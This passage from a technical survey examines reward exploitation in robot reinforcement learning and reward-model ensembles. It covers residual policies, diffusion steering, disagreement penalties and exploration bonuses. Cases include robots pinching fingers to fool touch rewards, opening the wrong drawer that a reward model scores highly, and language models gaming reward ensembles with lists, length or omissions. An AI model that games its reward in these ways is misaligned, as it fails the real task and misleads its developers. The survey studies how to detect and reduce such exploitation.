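In *Touch begins where vision ends*, Zhao, Haldar and colleagues (2025) trained corrections to a cloned policy on a physical arm for four precise tasks, such as inserting a USB plug. A person marked each attempt as a success or failure, and the robot also received a reward based on its distance from the goal. With 32 demonstrations and 45 minutes of practice per task, success rose from 21 of 40 trials with the cloned policy to 37 of 40 with the corrections. A residual policy can therefore improve substantially on a cloned policy when the reward is reliable. Neither study used a learned visual reward or tested whether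 the residual form limits exploitation of reward errors.

### FISH and the optimal-transport reward

Haldar, Pari and colleagues (2023), in *Teach a Robot to FISH*, used a reward computed from images. FISH starts with one to three demonstrations totaling less than a minute. Its base policies are deliberately simple. On a four-fingered hand and a mobile robot, the base policy replays the demonstrated actions. On a robot arm, it finds the demonstration images most similar to the current one and blends the actions recorded with them. FISH trains only the correction to the base policy, during at most 20 minutes of practice with the object or the robot in new positions.

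FISH uses the same kind of image-matching reward as ROT. A network turns each image into a list of features, and C_{t,t′} is the cosine distance between the features of rollout frame t and demonstration frame t′. An optimal-transport algorithm then pairs up the two sets of frames. With T frames in each video, every frame has a weight of 1/T, which the algorithm can split among several frames of the other video. It finds the pairing μ* with the lowest total cost, and the reward for frame t is

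r_t = −Σ_{t′} C_{t,t′} μ*_{t,t′}.

A rollout that reproduces the demonstration exactly scores zero, the highest possible value. But the pairing ignores order, so the same images played backwards would also score zero.

The features come from a network that Haldar and colleagues trained by behavior cloning on the demonstrations and then froze. If the network kept learning, the reward would change during training. With an unfrozen network, success at picking up a dollar bill fell from 80% to 0%, though success at flipping a bagel stayed at 90%.

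FISH succeeded in 93% of trials on average over nine tasks, while its base policies succeeded in at most 30% on any task. ROT, which fine-tunes a cloned policy instead of freezing it, averaged 24%. Freezing the base is probably not the only reason for the difference, because ROT started from cloned policies that often failed completely with so little data.

FISH can also limit the correction to certain parts of the action. In the bagel task, Haldar and colleagues allowed only vertical corrections, which made learning faster than correcting the gripper's full position and orientation. This restricts the correction much more than a bound on its size does, but someone has to know in advance which directions matter.

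They also tried keeping the corrections close to zero early in training, with a weight that adapts as ROT's does. Success fell from 90% to 40% on the bagel and from 80% to 40% on the dollar bill because the corrections became too small to improve much on the base policy. The base policies were weak and the reward was fairly good, so staying close to the base kept the robot from learning the task.

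### Exploitation by a residual policy

*See to Touch* (Guzey, Dai and colleagues, 2023) applies FISH to a robot hand with touch sensors. Its method, TAVI, uses a replay of a single demonstration as its base, and the correction network receives both camera images and touch readings. When the reward compared touch readings as well as camera images with the demonstration, the policy sometimes learned to exploit it, for example by pinching the fingers together, which activated the sensors without moving the object. Guzey and colleagues explain that the touch signal from picking up a thin object closely resembles the signal from pinching.

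They removed touch from the reward but kept it as an input to the policy. Average success over six tasks was 35% with a reward based on images and touch, and 73% with one based on images alone. They attribute the difference to noise that the touch readings added to the reward, but don't report how often the robot pinched its fingers. The pinching therefore shows that exploitation can happen under a residual policy, but not that exploitation caused the entire drop in success.

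TAVI also limits corrections to selected parts of the action. For turning over an eraser, it can change two joints of the middle finger and three of the thumb. For separating stacked bowls, it can change the sideways position of the arm and one thumb joint. These limits rule out many irrelevant movements, but they can't easily rule out pinching on a task that requires a grip, because the robot needs the same thumb and finger joints to hold an eraser as to press its fingertips together.

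The optimal-transport reward caused another problem on these tasks. When every frame was included, a failed rollout could score well because the algorithm could match its early frames to late frames of the demonstration. Guzey and colleagues instead compared the last ten frames of the rollout with the final frame of the demonstration. Successes rose from 18 to 44 out of 60 trials. The residual form was the same in both cases, so the gain came from changing the reward.

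### Correcting only where the base policy is uncertain

A residual policy could also leave the base alone wherever the base is likely to be right. Dodeja, Schmeckpeper and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning With Uncertainty Estimation*, use the rule

a = π_b(s) if u(s) < τ, and a = π_b(s) + f(s) otherwise,

where u(s) estimates the base policy's uncertainty. One estimate is the distance from s to the nearest state in the demonstrations. Another is the variance among the actions proposed by several base policies. The threshold starts at U and decays with the number of training steps n:

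τ = U e^{−n/N}.

The results were similar for N between 300,000 and 500,000 steps. With N = 300,000, the threshold falls to 5% of its initial value after 900,000 steps. It eventually approaches zero, and the correction then acts everywhere.

Dodeja and colleagues used the true reward, so it made sense to explore where the base policy is uncertain. On simulated manipulation tasks, their method mostly matched or outperformed other residual and fine-tuning methods. With a constant threshold, the robot could not improve much on the base policy. When the threshold decayed only to a fixed minimum, the success rate leveled off lower than when it decayed to zero. Permanently protecting the base policy's behavior therefore also reduced performance.

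With a learned reward, the rule could direct exploration toward states where the reward is least reliable. This is most likely when the reward and the base policy come from the same demonstrations, as in FISH. Neither is based on data from states far from those demonstrations, so the correction becomes active where the reward has to extrapolate. On the cloth task, a gripper that has moved on without the cloth is in such a state, and the correction could learn to hover. An uncertainty penalty on the reward would instead discourage the robot from entering these states.

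For a general-purpose reward model like Robometer, the overlap is less certain. It was trained on data from many other robots and may score a state reliably even if the ten local demonstrations never reached it. But states far from successful demonstrations are often failures, and failures are scarce in most reward training data too. The rule also misses errors on familiar footage. Even when a robot confidently moves food toward a pot, a reward model can misjudge which food it is.

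The base policy's own confidence can also be misleading. In two versions of a simulated kitchen, the base policies had learned from undirected play instead of purposeful demonstrations. Distance to the data was therefore a poor indicator of whether an action was correct, and the method did not improve on the base policies. Variance among several policies worked better.

### Steering a diffusion policy

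Let w be the random noise from which a diffusion policy starts. If the denoising adds no further randomness, the action is a fixed function of the observation and w:

a = G(s, w).

Normally the robot draws w at random. DSRL, short for diffusion steering via reinforcement learning, freezes G and trains a small policy to choose w. For this policy, w is the action and G is part of the environment, so standard reinforcement learning algorithms can train it without computing gradients through the denoising steps.

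If the chosen noise stays within its usual range, every action is one that the frozen policy could have taken in that state. A residual policy has no such guarantee. But the guarantee covers only single actions, and whole episodes can still be extremely unusual because small choices add up, as small residual corrections do. Suppose half of all noise values move the gripper slightly upward, and steering picks one of those at each of 75 decisions. The frozen policy would produce such an episode with probability 2^{−75}, or about 3 in 10^{23}.

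Lee and colleagues used DSRL to decide what kind of score RoboReward should give. On three simulated tasks, they steered a diffusion policy with reward models trained on the simulator's labels. Models that estimated progress, either continuously or in five grades, worked nearly as well as the true reward. A model that predicted only success or failure did much worse, possibly because it gives full reward to any failure it mistakes for a success, while a progress model may be off by only one grade.

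Across tasks and reward models, lower average scoring error correlated with higher success after training (0.83). Lee and colleagues conclude that accuracy on recorded episodes is a good predictor of how useful a reward will be. When they used the 8-billion-parameter RoboReward for reinforcement learning on a real robot, it led to higher success than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general robotics model from Google, and narrowed the gap to rewards given by people.

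RoboReward's false positives did cause trouble in other experiments. According to Luo and colleagues, Robometer found that RoboReward gave high scores to robots that acted on the wrong object, and that these scores reinforced the mistake during practice.

### A choice among 24 noise sequences

Luo and colleagues tested a very restricted form of steering alongside their main experiments. They froze a diffusion policy, fixed 24 noise sequences, and trained only a selector that picked one sequence at the start of each episode. For the drawer task, the selector consisted of 24 numbers that set the probabilities of the sequences, and it did not use the image. Training started with all sequences equally likely.

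Three runs used PPO. Two used GRPO, an algorithm that compares each episode's score with those of three others and includes a KL penalty toward the uniform choice, here with a weight of 0.04. The PPO runs had an entropy bonus, which has the same effect as such a penalty. For a selector p and the uniform choice over 24 sequences,

KL(p ‖ uniform) = ln 24 − H(p),

so rewarding the entropy H(p) penalizes the KL divergence.

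These are the outcomes on the drawer task, with Robometer as the reward and with the simulator's measure of task completion as the true reward:

| Run | Trials | Successes: initial / Robometer / true reward | Wrong-object failures: initial / Robometer / true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO 1 | 32 | 4 / 3 / 24 | 9 / 24 / 2 |
| PPO 2 | 32 | 11 / 2 / 19 | 4 / 28 / 3 |
| PPO 3 | 32 | 6 / 2 / 18 | 6 / 28 / 4 |
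| GRPO 1 | 64 | 12 / 4 / 54 | 8 / 54 / 1 |
| GRPO 2 | 64 | 10 / 4 / 58 | 14 / 53 / 0 |

With Robometer, the robot opened the wrong drawer in most trials and the success rate fell in all five runs, although the drop was within the margin of error in two of them. With the true reward, the same 24 sequences were enough for 58 successes in 64 trials. The frozen policy already contained both a good solution and a bad one, and the reward determined which one training selected.

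The KL penalty was too weak to prevent this. The selector's divergence from the uniform choice is largest when it picks the same sequence every time, at ln 24, or 3.18 nats. With a weight of 0.04, the penalty is therefore at most 0.13, while Robometer's average score rose by 0.49 and 0.42 in the two GRPO runs. GRPO also divides score differences by their spread within each group, which further increases their weight relative to the penalty.

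Luo and colleagues got a better result when they trained the whole of the same denoiser with Robometer. Success rose, and wrong-object failures rose by only 3.8 percentage points, compared with 47 to 75 points for the selectors. The selectors' choices diverged from uniform by 2.07 nats on average, which is about as concentrated as an equal choice among three sequences. That divergence is for a whole episode, whereas the fully trained policies moved a similar distance at every decision. Restricting the policy to a small space seems to have made it easier to find the behavior that Robometer scored highest, while training the whole denoiser changed outcomes less, for better or worse.

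### Why the frozen policy's own behavior is not safe

The selector can only change how often each of the 24 sequences runs, so it can't do anything that none of them produces. No sequence can become more than 24 times as likely as it was at the start, so an outcome that initially occurs in a share p₀ of episodes can reach at most 24 p₀. For example, a shortcut that starts in 1% of episodes could rise to at most 24%. This limit protects against rare exploits, and steering that picks new noise at every step lacks it. On the drawer task, though, wrong-object failures started at 12% to 28% of trials, which was too common for the limit to restrict them.

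Besides learning from demonstrations, the frozen drawer policy had already gone through reinforcement learning against RoboReward and offline training weighted by Robometer's scores. In a small test, the offline training raised wrong-object failures from 1 to 7 of 32, so some of the bad behavior the selector found may have come from earlier reward exploitation. The stacking policy learned from imitation alone, but half of its demonstrations stacked the decoy. Staying near the reference policy therefore did not rule out the failure in either task.

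Luo and colleagues tried the selector on both tasks, with Robometer and with LIV, which scores how well the final image matches the instruction. Each stacking run counts twice in the table below because the team evaluated it with both decoy colors. A setting counts as amplified if the 95% interval for the change in wrong-object failures lies above zero.

| Task and reward | Amplified settings |
|---|---|
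| Drawer, Robometer | 5 of 5 |
| Drawer, LIV | 0 of 6 |
| Stacking with blue decoy, Robometer | 0 of 5 |
| Stacking with near-red decoy, Robometer | 2 of 5 |
| Stacking with blue decoy, LIV | 4 of 4 |
| Stacking with near-red decoy, LIV | 0 of 4 |
| All | 11 of 29 |

The policy was limited in much the same way throughout, but the results ranged from always amplifying the failure to never amplifying it. With LIV and the blue decoy, success fell in all four runs, in one from 24 of 64 trials to 3. Selectors trained on the true reward succeeded in 51 to 63 of 64 trials, yet LIV scored their behavior lower than the untrained selector's.

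Even where amplification did not occur, training sometimes did little to improve success. On the drawer task, the LIV reward did not encourage the wrong drawer, and training with it raised the LIV score in most runs, but success changed by no more than 7 trials out of 64 in either direction.

The selector also provides the cleanest test of the exponential tilt, because on the drawer task the tilt only has to reweight the 24 sequences by their average scores. Luo and colleagues estimated these averages from episodes that did not come from the selector they were predicting. Across 26 settings, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for success.

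In the drawer runs with Robometer, wrong-object failures also tended to increase more when they initially scored further above the average episode (a correlation of 0.80). The increase had little correlation with how well Robometer initially separated successes from wrong-object failures (0.10). This complicates Lee and colleagues' finding that accuracy predicts usefulness. They related average error to success, whereas Luo and colleagues looked at the growth of one particular failure, for which accuracy on other kinds of episodes matters little.

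### The same limits with a different reward

To test whether the selector was at fault, Luo and colleagues kept it and multiplied Robometer's score by the output of a verifier. The verifier is a small classifier trained on 384 episodes, with outcome labels from the simulator, to estimate whether the task succeeded. In the two GRPO runs, the robot succeeded in 56 and 52 of 64 trials, with no wrong-object failures. The verifier alone gave 55 and 53 successes, also with no wrong-object failures, so Robometer added no measurable benefit.

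Robometer's own recipe for reinforcement learning, however, does not remove the error. At each step, the robot receives the model's estimate of progress minus a penalty of 1, until the predicted probability of success passes 0.6. In the selector's drawer episodes, wrong-object failures that passed this threshold did so at step 236 of 300 on average, and successes at step 295, perhaps because the upper drawer was already partly open. A robot that opens the wrong drawer therefore stops being penalized sooner. The recipe's total reward ranked a random success above a random wrong-object failure only 12.5% of the time, compared with 19.5% for the final score alone.

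When Luo and colleagues trained the full denoiser on this total, starting from the imitation-only policy, wrong-object failures rose by 11.1 points and success rose by 5.7 points. Applied to the selector, the tilt predicts that wrong-object failures would rise by 62 points and success would fall by 8.7 points at the distance the trained selectors had reached.

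## Ensembles of reward models and the disagreement penalty

Freezing the demonstration policy and limiting what the robot could learn did not correct Robometer's errors. An uncertainty penalty changes the reward instead. One form, the disagreement penalty, uses an ensemble of reward models to score the same rollout and subtracts from the reward an amount proportional to the spread of their scores.

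### Building an ensemble

An ensemble helps only if its members make different mistakes, so its designers have to decide what to vary between them. The easiest thing to vary is the random seed. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models for text on identical data, starting from the same pretrained network. The seed affected only the initial weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the training examples.

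Members can also learn from different data. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) describes five reward networks for simulated locomotion, each trained on its own random pairs of clips from ranked attempts. Dividing a fixed dataset among the members, however, leaves each with less to learn from. Coste and colleagues gave every member all the data because smaller sets produced less accurate models.

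An ensemble needs less computation if its reward models share one large network, the backbone, and several small output layers, called heads, each turn the backbone's features into a score. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three heads on one language model led to about the same final quality as three separate models, and they needed one pass through the training data instead of three. But no head can use a detail that the backbone's features omit.

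Starting from different pretrained backbones is the option that takes the most compute. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then trained each five times as a reward model. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model and differed only in reward-model training.

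### Combining the scores

Let r̂₁, …, r̂_k be the scores that k members give a rollout. Their mean m and standard deviation s are

m = (1/k) Σ_i r̂_i, s = √[ (1/k) Σ_i (r̂_i − m)² ].

The policy can then train on one of three rewards:

- the mean, m;
- the minimum, min_i r̂_i;
- the mean with a disagreement penalty, m − λs.

Coste and colleagues subtract λ times the variance s² instead of the standard deviation. *Policy Optimized Text-to-Image Pipeline Design* (2025) uses a threshold on s, setting the reward to the mean when s is below the threshold and to zero when it is above.

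For two members with scores a and b, the mean is (a + b)/2 and the standard deviation is |a − b|/2. With λ = 1, the penalized score is therefore the lower of the two.

Larger ensembles behave differently. Suppose four of five members give a rollout 0.9 and the fifth gives 0.1. The mean is 0.74 and the standard deviation is 0.32, so the penalized score at λ = 1 is 0.42, well above the minimum of 0.1. The penalized score falls to the minimum only at λ = 2. If instead one member gives 0.9 and four give 0.1, the mean is 0.26 and the standard deviation is still 0.32, so the penalized score at λ = 1 is −0.06, lower than any member's score. The penalty therefore more than cancels the effect of the lone high score on the mean, even when that member is the only one to score a successful rollout correctly.

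All these rules assume that the members use the same scale. Reward models trained on comparisons often don't, because adding a constant to every score for a given prompt leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a training term that pulls the two scores in each comparison toward a sum of zero. The locomotion method divides each network's output by its standard deviation. Visual rewards need similar adjustment. On the same drawer rollouts, Luo and colleagues measured an average score of 0.32 from Robometer and 0.79 from RoboReward's 8-billion-parameter version, though both score from 0 to 1.

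### When the penalty reverses a ranking

In the earlier cloth example, a reward model scored hovering over the corner at 0.9 and a proper fold at 0.6. Suppose that model is the first of three. The second scores hovering at 0.9 and the fold at 0.55, and the third scores hovering at 0.3 and the fold at 0.65.

| Combined reward | Hovering | Fold |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.55 |
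| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Mean minus variance | 0.62 | 0.60 |

Hovering still has the higher mean reward. Subtracting the standard deviation ranks the fold first, as it would for any λ above about 0.41. Subtracting the variance instead requires a λ of about 1.3, because the standard deviations are below 1 and squaring them makes them smaller. Values of λ may therefore not be comparable between papers that penalize the standard deviation and papers that penalize the variance.

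The exponential tilt gives the effect on an ideally trained policy. Suppose, as before, that the unwanted behavior initially appears in 10% of rollouts and β = 0.1. Training on the first model alone would raise that share to 69%. Training on the ensemble's mean would raise it to 23%, and adding the disagreement penalty at λ = 1 would lower it to about 3%.

### When the members share an error

The penalty worked because the third model scored hovering correctly. The drawer-task averages from Luo and colleagues suggest what happens when no member does. The following table treats Robometer and RoboReward as a two-member ensemble with λ = 1. It is only an illustration, because Luo and colleagues did not train on this combination, the two scales are uncalibrated, and the calculation uses class averages instead of individual rollouts.

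| Rollouts of the initial policy | Robometer | RoboReward | Mean | Standard deviation | Penalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Wrong-object failures | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| All rollouts | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

After the penalty, wrong-object failures still score 0.29 above the average rollout, so by the weak-optimization rule they should become more frequent. The gap was about 0.22 for the mean. The penalty widened it by lowering scores most on rollouts that make little progress, where the two models disagree most.

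Some of that difference comes from RoboReward's higher scores overall. We can remove this part by rescaling each model's scores so that successes average 1 and failures other than wrong-object ones average 0. Wrong-object failures then score 0.93 with Robometer and 1.0 with RoboReward, while the average rollout scores about 0.3 with both. Both models therefore score opening the wrong drawer about as highly as success. They share this error, so their agreement is no evidence that the score is right. Training against either model alone made the robot open the wrong drawer more often.

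A second ensemble member would be more useful if it had learned from different information. In their second drawer study, Luo and colleagues again used a verifier trained on outcome labels. The verifier gave the initial policy's wrong-object failures an average score of 0.05, below its overall average of 0.12, while Robometer gave them 0.70, above its overall average of 0.34. Taking the lower of the two scores would put these failures below average.

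Luo and colleagues instead multiplied the scores and trained the whole denoiser on the product. Success rose by 15.5 percentage points and wrong-object failures fell by 0.6 points. With Robometer alone, success rose by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures rose by 3.8. As with the selector, the verifier alone did just as well, raising success by 15.8 points and reducing wrong-object failures by 1.2.

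### What ensembles improved in language models

Most of the evidence on reward ensembles comes from language models. Coste and colleagues adapted Gao and colleagues' setup, in which smaller reward models learn from a gold model's labels. In half of their experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

The first experiments used best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With n up to 12,500, ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single reward model by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. As n grew, the gold score never turned downward with the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did with the mean when the labels were noisy.

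Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing final quality. With a single reward model, the coefficient had to be 20 times as large, and final quality suffered.

Coste and colleagues also tracked the ensemble's variance during training. With noisy labels, the variance grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the ensemble's mean reward, but only about 20% when it trained with the penalty. The unpenalized policy had evidently moved toward answers that some of the reward models scored too highly.

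These conditions favored the ensemble. The gold model that measured quality had also produced the labels, and random flips have no consistent direction, so little in the data led every member to reward the same wrong feature. Human labels can have consistent biases, which every member could learn.

### Errors that survived

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for two of their three tasks. For each task and model size, their 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data, with standard deviations of at most 1.2 percentage points. The models differed far more on optimized text. When two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 outputs, they gave their highest scores to different outputs more than half the time.

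This variety made the ensembles useful. On a task of summarizing online posts, a larger reward model compared the summaries chosen by each method with summaries from the starting policy:

| Reward used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five models, same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Mean of five models, different pretraining | 90.0% |

The rule for combining scores made little difference, and the plain mean usually did as well, or nearly as well, as any other. So most of the gain came from averaging varied models, and penalizing their disagreement added little.

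In reinforcement learning, the larger reward model's score sometimes fell while the training reward rose. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles of differently pretrained reward models. A separate language model that had not seen the preference data detected more reward hacking than the larger reward model. An evaluator trained on the same data as the ensemble can share its errors and miss reward hacking.

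Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for changes in the text that no ensemble prevented:

- A chat assistant began to answer in lists. In the preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After training on the ensemble, the share was roughly 50%, about the same as with three of its members individually.
- Summaries of online posts doubled in length, and the longest sequence of characters they had in common with the original post also doubled. Annotators had only slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying.
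- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. Saying less is an easy way to avoid false statements, and every reward model rewarded it.

In each case, the members gave high scores to the same superficial feature, and the ensemble's combined score rewarded the policy for exaggerating it far beyond anything in the training data.

### Why disagreement can stay low

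Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples, but underestimate it far from the data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same direction.

A small example shows how the penalty fails there. Suppose three reward models add 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 to a summary's score for every extra 100 characters. For 1,000 extra characters, the mean bonus is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.16. Disagreement increases as summaries get longer and move further from the data, but the mean bonus increases in proportion, so with λ = 1 the penalized score still rises by 0.084 per 100 characters. The penalty would discourage longer summaries only if λ were above about 6.

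Another problem is that visual rewards often have an upper limit, which leaves the ensemble members little room to disagree about the highest-scoring rollouts, the ones that training favors most. If all scores lie between 0 and 1 and their average is m, the standard deviation can be at most √(m(1 − m)). For an average of 0.95, the standard deviation is at most 0.22, so with λ = 1 the penalized score is at least 0.73.

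Adding members doesn't solve the problem of shared error. If each member's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the mean's error is

σ² [ ρ + (1 − ρ)/k ].

For ρ = 0.5, five members reduce the variance to 0.6σ², and a hundred reduce it only to 0.505σ². Meanwhile, the expected squared spread of their errors, if these average zero, is

σ² (1 − ρ)(k − 1)/k,

which falls to zero as ρ approaches 1. The disagreement penalty therefore responds only to the part of the error that the members do not share. Coste and colleagues saw a noticeable gain from a fourth member but little from a fifth, which is consistent with errors that partly overlap, though their experiment did not measure the overlap.

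### Later work on ensembles

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) found that single reward networks in a small grid world gave some states outside their training data very high scores by accident, which is the kind of error that averaging handles best. An ensemble of five networks produced lower peak scores, and new policies trained on its reward did at least as well as the policies that had learned alongside the reward model.

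Averaging reward models can greatly reduce the largest errors. If one network's errors in 1,000 unfamiliar states are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest is about 3.2 on average. Averaging the predictions of five networks with independent errors lowers this to about 1.4. A policy trained to maximize the score then has less error to exploit, even without a disagreement penalty.

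Other work has tried to estimate uncertainty with less computation than a full ensemble. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles whose members each had a small set of trainable weights inside the backbone (LoRA) resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of separate output heads. It also describes averaging the parameters of several reward models to produce a single model. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025), one model outputs a distribution of scores for each answer. The method estimates uncertainty by comparing that distribution with those for recent answers, then subtracts λ times that estimate from the reward. With all of these methods, a bias in the common training data can still affect every score.

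### Few direct tests on robots

Few experiments have directly tested a disagreement penalty on learned visual rewards in robot control. The closest ones apply the penalty to models that predict the results of a robot's actions.

*A Control-Centric Benchmark for Video Prediction* (2023) tested four video-prediction models as an ensemble. A planner predicted the result of each possible action sequence, scored it with one randomly chosen model, and subtracted a penalty based on the largest deviation of any model from the average prediction. This improved performance at pushing an upright block off a table. On two other tasks, the ensemble performed about the same as a single model or slightly worse. Each setting had only two runs, and the simple implementation multiplied the computation needed for training and prediction by the number of models.

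In *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) trained policies for a four-legged robot and a humanoid from recorded data. Training took place in a learned model of the robot's movement, which had five prediction heads on a shared backbone. At each imagined step, they reduced the reward by λ times the variance among the heads' predictions.

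The variance closely tracked the actual prediction error over long imagined rollouts. When λ was too small, policies did well in imagined rollouts but poorly under the real dynamics. When it was too large, they became overly cautious. An intermediate value worked on the physical robots.

This is encouraging for the penalty as a technique, but predicting movement differs from judging success. A recording shows where the robot's leg went, so developers can compare disagreement with real errors without extra labels. A video doesn't include the correct reward, so testing whether an ensemble's disagreement reveals reward errors requires outcome labels, including labels for failures, and those are scarce.

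### Different wordings of the same instruction

A single vision-language reward model can also produce several scores for one rollout if developers reword the instruction. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the scores change. Its benchmark contains 2,390 real robot trajectories, graded for progress from 1 to 5, and 21,673 rewordings of the instructions that preserve their meaning. In one example, a model gave the same video a 1 for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and a 5 for "After picking radish, place in pink bowl".

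A score crossing occurs when a trajectory gets a failing grade (1 or 2) under one wording and a passing grade (4 or 5) under another. The following rates are for rewordings that replaced an action with the desired result or the reverse, which were generally the hardest. Average error is the distance between the model's mean grade across wordings and the human grade.

| Reward model | Score crossings | Average error |
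|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60.7% | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.1 | 30.0% | 1.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.4% | 0.97 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 11.4% | 0.45 |
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 8.6% | 0.46 |

The instability affects which behavior a reward would favor. Jeung and colleagues had each model choose the best of 20 trajectories. Gemini's choices had an average true grade of 3.22 out of a possible 4.56, hardly better than the 3.16 from random selection. GPT-5.1's choices averaged 3.74 and Claude's 3.98. The three models had nearly the same average error, so stability seems to matter separately from accuracy.

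Averaging the scores over five more rewordings reduced crossings and average error, but many crossings remained and each trajectory required several queries. Jeung and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model with an extra loss equal to λ times the variance of its scores across wordings. Crossings fell from 20% to 5.7%, and average error fell from 1.02 to 0.37. But they trained the model on progress grades at the same time, so the variance term was not responsible for the whole improvement.

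Stable scores can still be wrong. RoboReward was among the most stable models on this benchmark, yet it gave wrong-object failures on the drawer task an average score of 0.95. Training a model to give the same score for every wording may also make disagreement less useful as a warning, because any remaining errors will be more consistent.

### Naming a different object

Luo and colleagues changed the meaning of the instruction instead. They took 3,584 drawer rollouts from the initial policy and six trained policies, kept the video frames fixed, and had Robometer score them again under other instructions:

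| Instruction | Successes (middle drawer opened) | Wrong-object failures (upper drawer opened) |
|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Open the top drawer | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Open the bottom drawer | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Robometer's scores depend strongly on the kind of action in the instruction but hardly on which drawer it names. When the instruction is about a cup, every score is close to zero. But when the instruction was to open the top drawer, rollouts that opened it scored lower than rollouts that opened the middle one. RoboReward made the same mistake, with average grades of 4.83 out of 5 for the top drawer and 4.91 for the middle one.

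Subtracting the score for the wrong drawer from the score for the right one makes Robometer's reward worse at separating successes from wrong-object failures. If the model applied the instruction correctly, the difference would be large and positive for successes and large and negative for wrong-object failures. Instead, it averages −0.07 for successes and +0.02 for wrong-object failures. The difference ranks a random success above a random wrong-object failure only 19% of the time, compared with 58% for the original score.

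The swap is still a useful diagnostic. It needs no additional robot rollouts, and if changing the named object barely changes the score, the reward does not reliably depend on that object. Rewording the instruction can't show this, because every rewording names the same drawer.

### Disagreement as an exploration bonus

Some methods add disagreement to the reward instead of subtracting it. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced one called RUNE. A teacher repeatedly compares pairs of short clips of the robot's behavior, and three reward models learn from the answers. The policy then trains on

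m + κ_t s, with κ_t = κ₀(1 − ρ)^t,

where κ_t is the weight of the bonus at training step t and ρ is here its rate of decay. Large disagreement suggests that the teacher has said little about similar behavior. The bonus encourages the robot to try it, which gives the teacher new clips to compare, and the reward models improve.

Liang, Shu and colleagues tested RUNE on simulated manipulation tasks with 5,000 comparisons per task. Success rates rose from 94% to 99% at opening a drawer, from 80% to 90% at sweeping, and from 66% to 80% at unlocking a door. These are averages of five runs, and the standard deviation between runs on the door task was about 40 points, so that difference could be due to chance. A program made the comparisons using the true reward, so new comparisons corrected the reward models without adding human errors.

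The idea is older than reward ensembles of this kind. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) rewarded a robot for visiting states where several models predicted different outcomes. Because the models kept learning from what the robot found, disagreement decreased in states it had explored.

Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *MURAL*, obtained a similar bonus from a classifier that estimates whether a state is a success. For each new state, the method asks how well the classifier could fit the data if that state were a success, and how well if it were a failure. When the state is unlike anything in the data, both labels fit easily and the reward is close to one half. If the classifier treats every state separately, the reward is exactly

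(G + 1)/(N + G + 2),

where G is the number of times the state appears among the examples of success and N is the number of times the policy has visited it. A state that is not among the examples earns 1/2 before the first visit, 1/12 after ten visits and 1/100 after 98.

Uncertainty therefore raises the reward of an unfamiliar state, but only temporarily, because the method keeps adding the policy's own states to the classifier's examples of failure. In simulated mazes and robot tasks, MURAL generally learned faster than a method with an ordinary success classifier. The classifier received positions and other state information from the simulator, so these experiments do not test a reward based on images.

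The harm a bonus or a penalty can do depends on whether the reward model can still learn. With a bonus of one standard deviation, the three models from the cloth example give hovering a score of 0.98 and folding 0.64, so the robot hovers more. If a teacher then compares the two and prefers the fold, retraining lowers the score for hovering, though some robot time has been wasted. If the reward model is frozen, as Robometer was on the drawer task, nothing corrects the score and the bonus strengthens the exploit.

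The penalty lowers the score for hovering to 0.42, below the 0.56 for folding. But the same three scores, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, could also belong to a new and better way of folding that one model fails to recognize. The new fold would also get 0.42, and the robot would keep using the familiar one. Since the robot would rarely try the new fold, a teacher would have little chance to label it, and the models would continue to disagree.

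*UBP2* (2026) explores optimistically while it can still query for preferences, then switches to a learned policy when its query budget runs out. It also separates uncertainty due to missing data from noise in the reward model's predictions. Only the first is a good reason to explore, because more labels reduce it.

Even then, the teacher can correct a shared error only if they see it. One method in *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, selects the pairs of clips to show the teacher by how much the ensemble's predicted preferences vary. If every member scores a success and a wrong-object failure equally, they all predict a tie, so the variance is zero and the method doesn't select that pair. Another method in the benchmark selects pairs for which a single model's prediction is closest to even, so it would rank that pair first.

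## Measuring demonstration support and withholding uncertain reward

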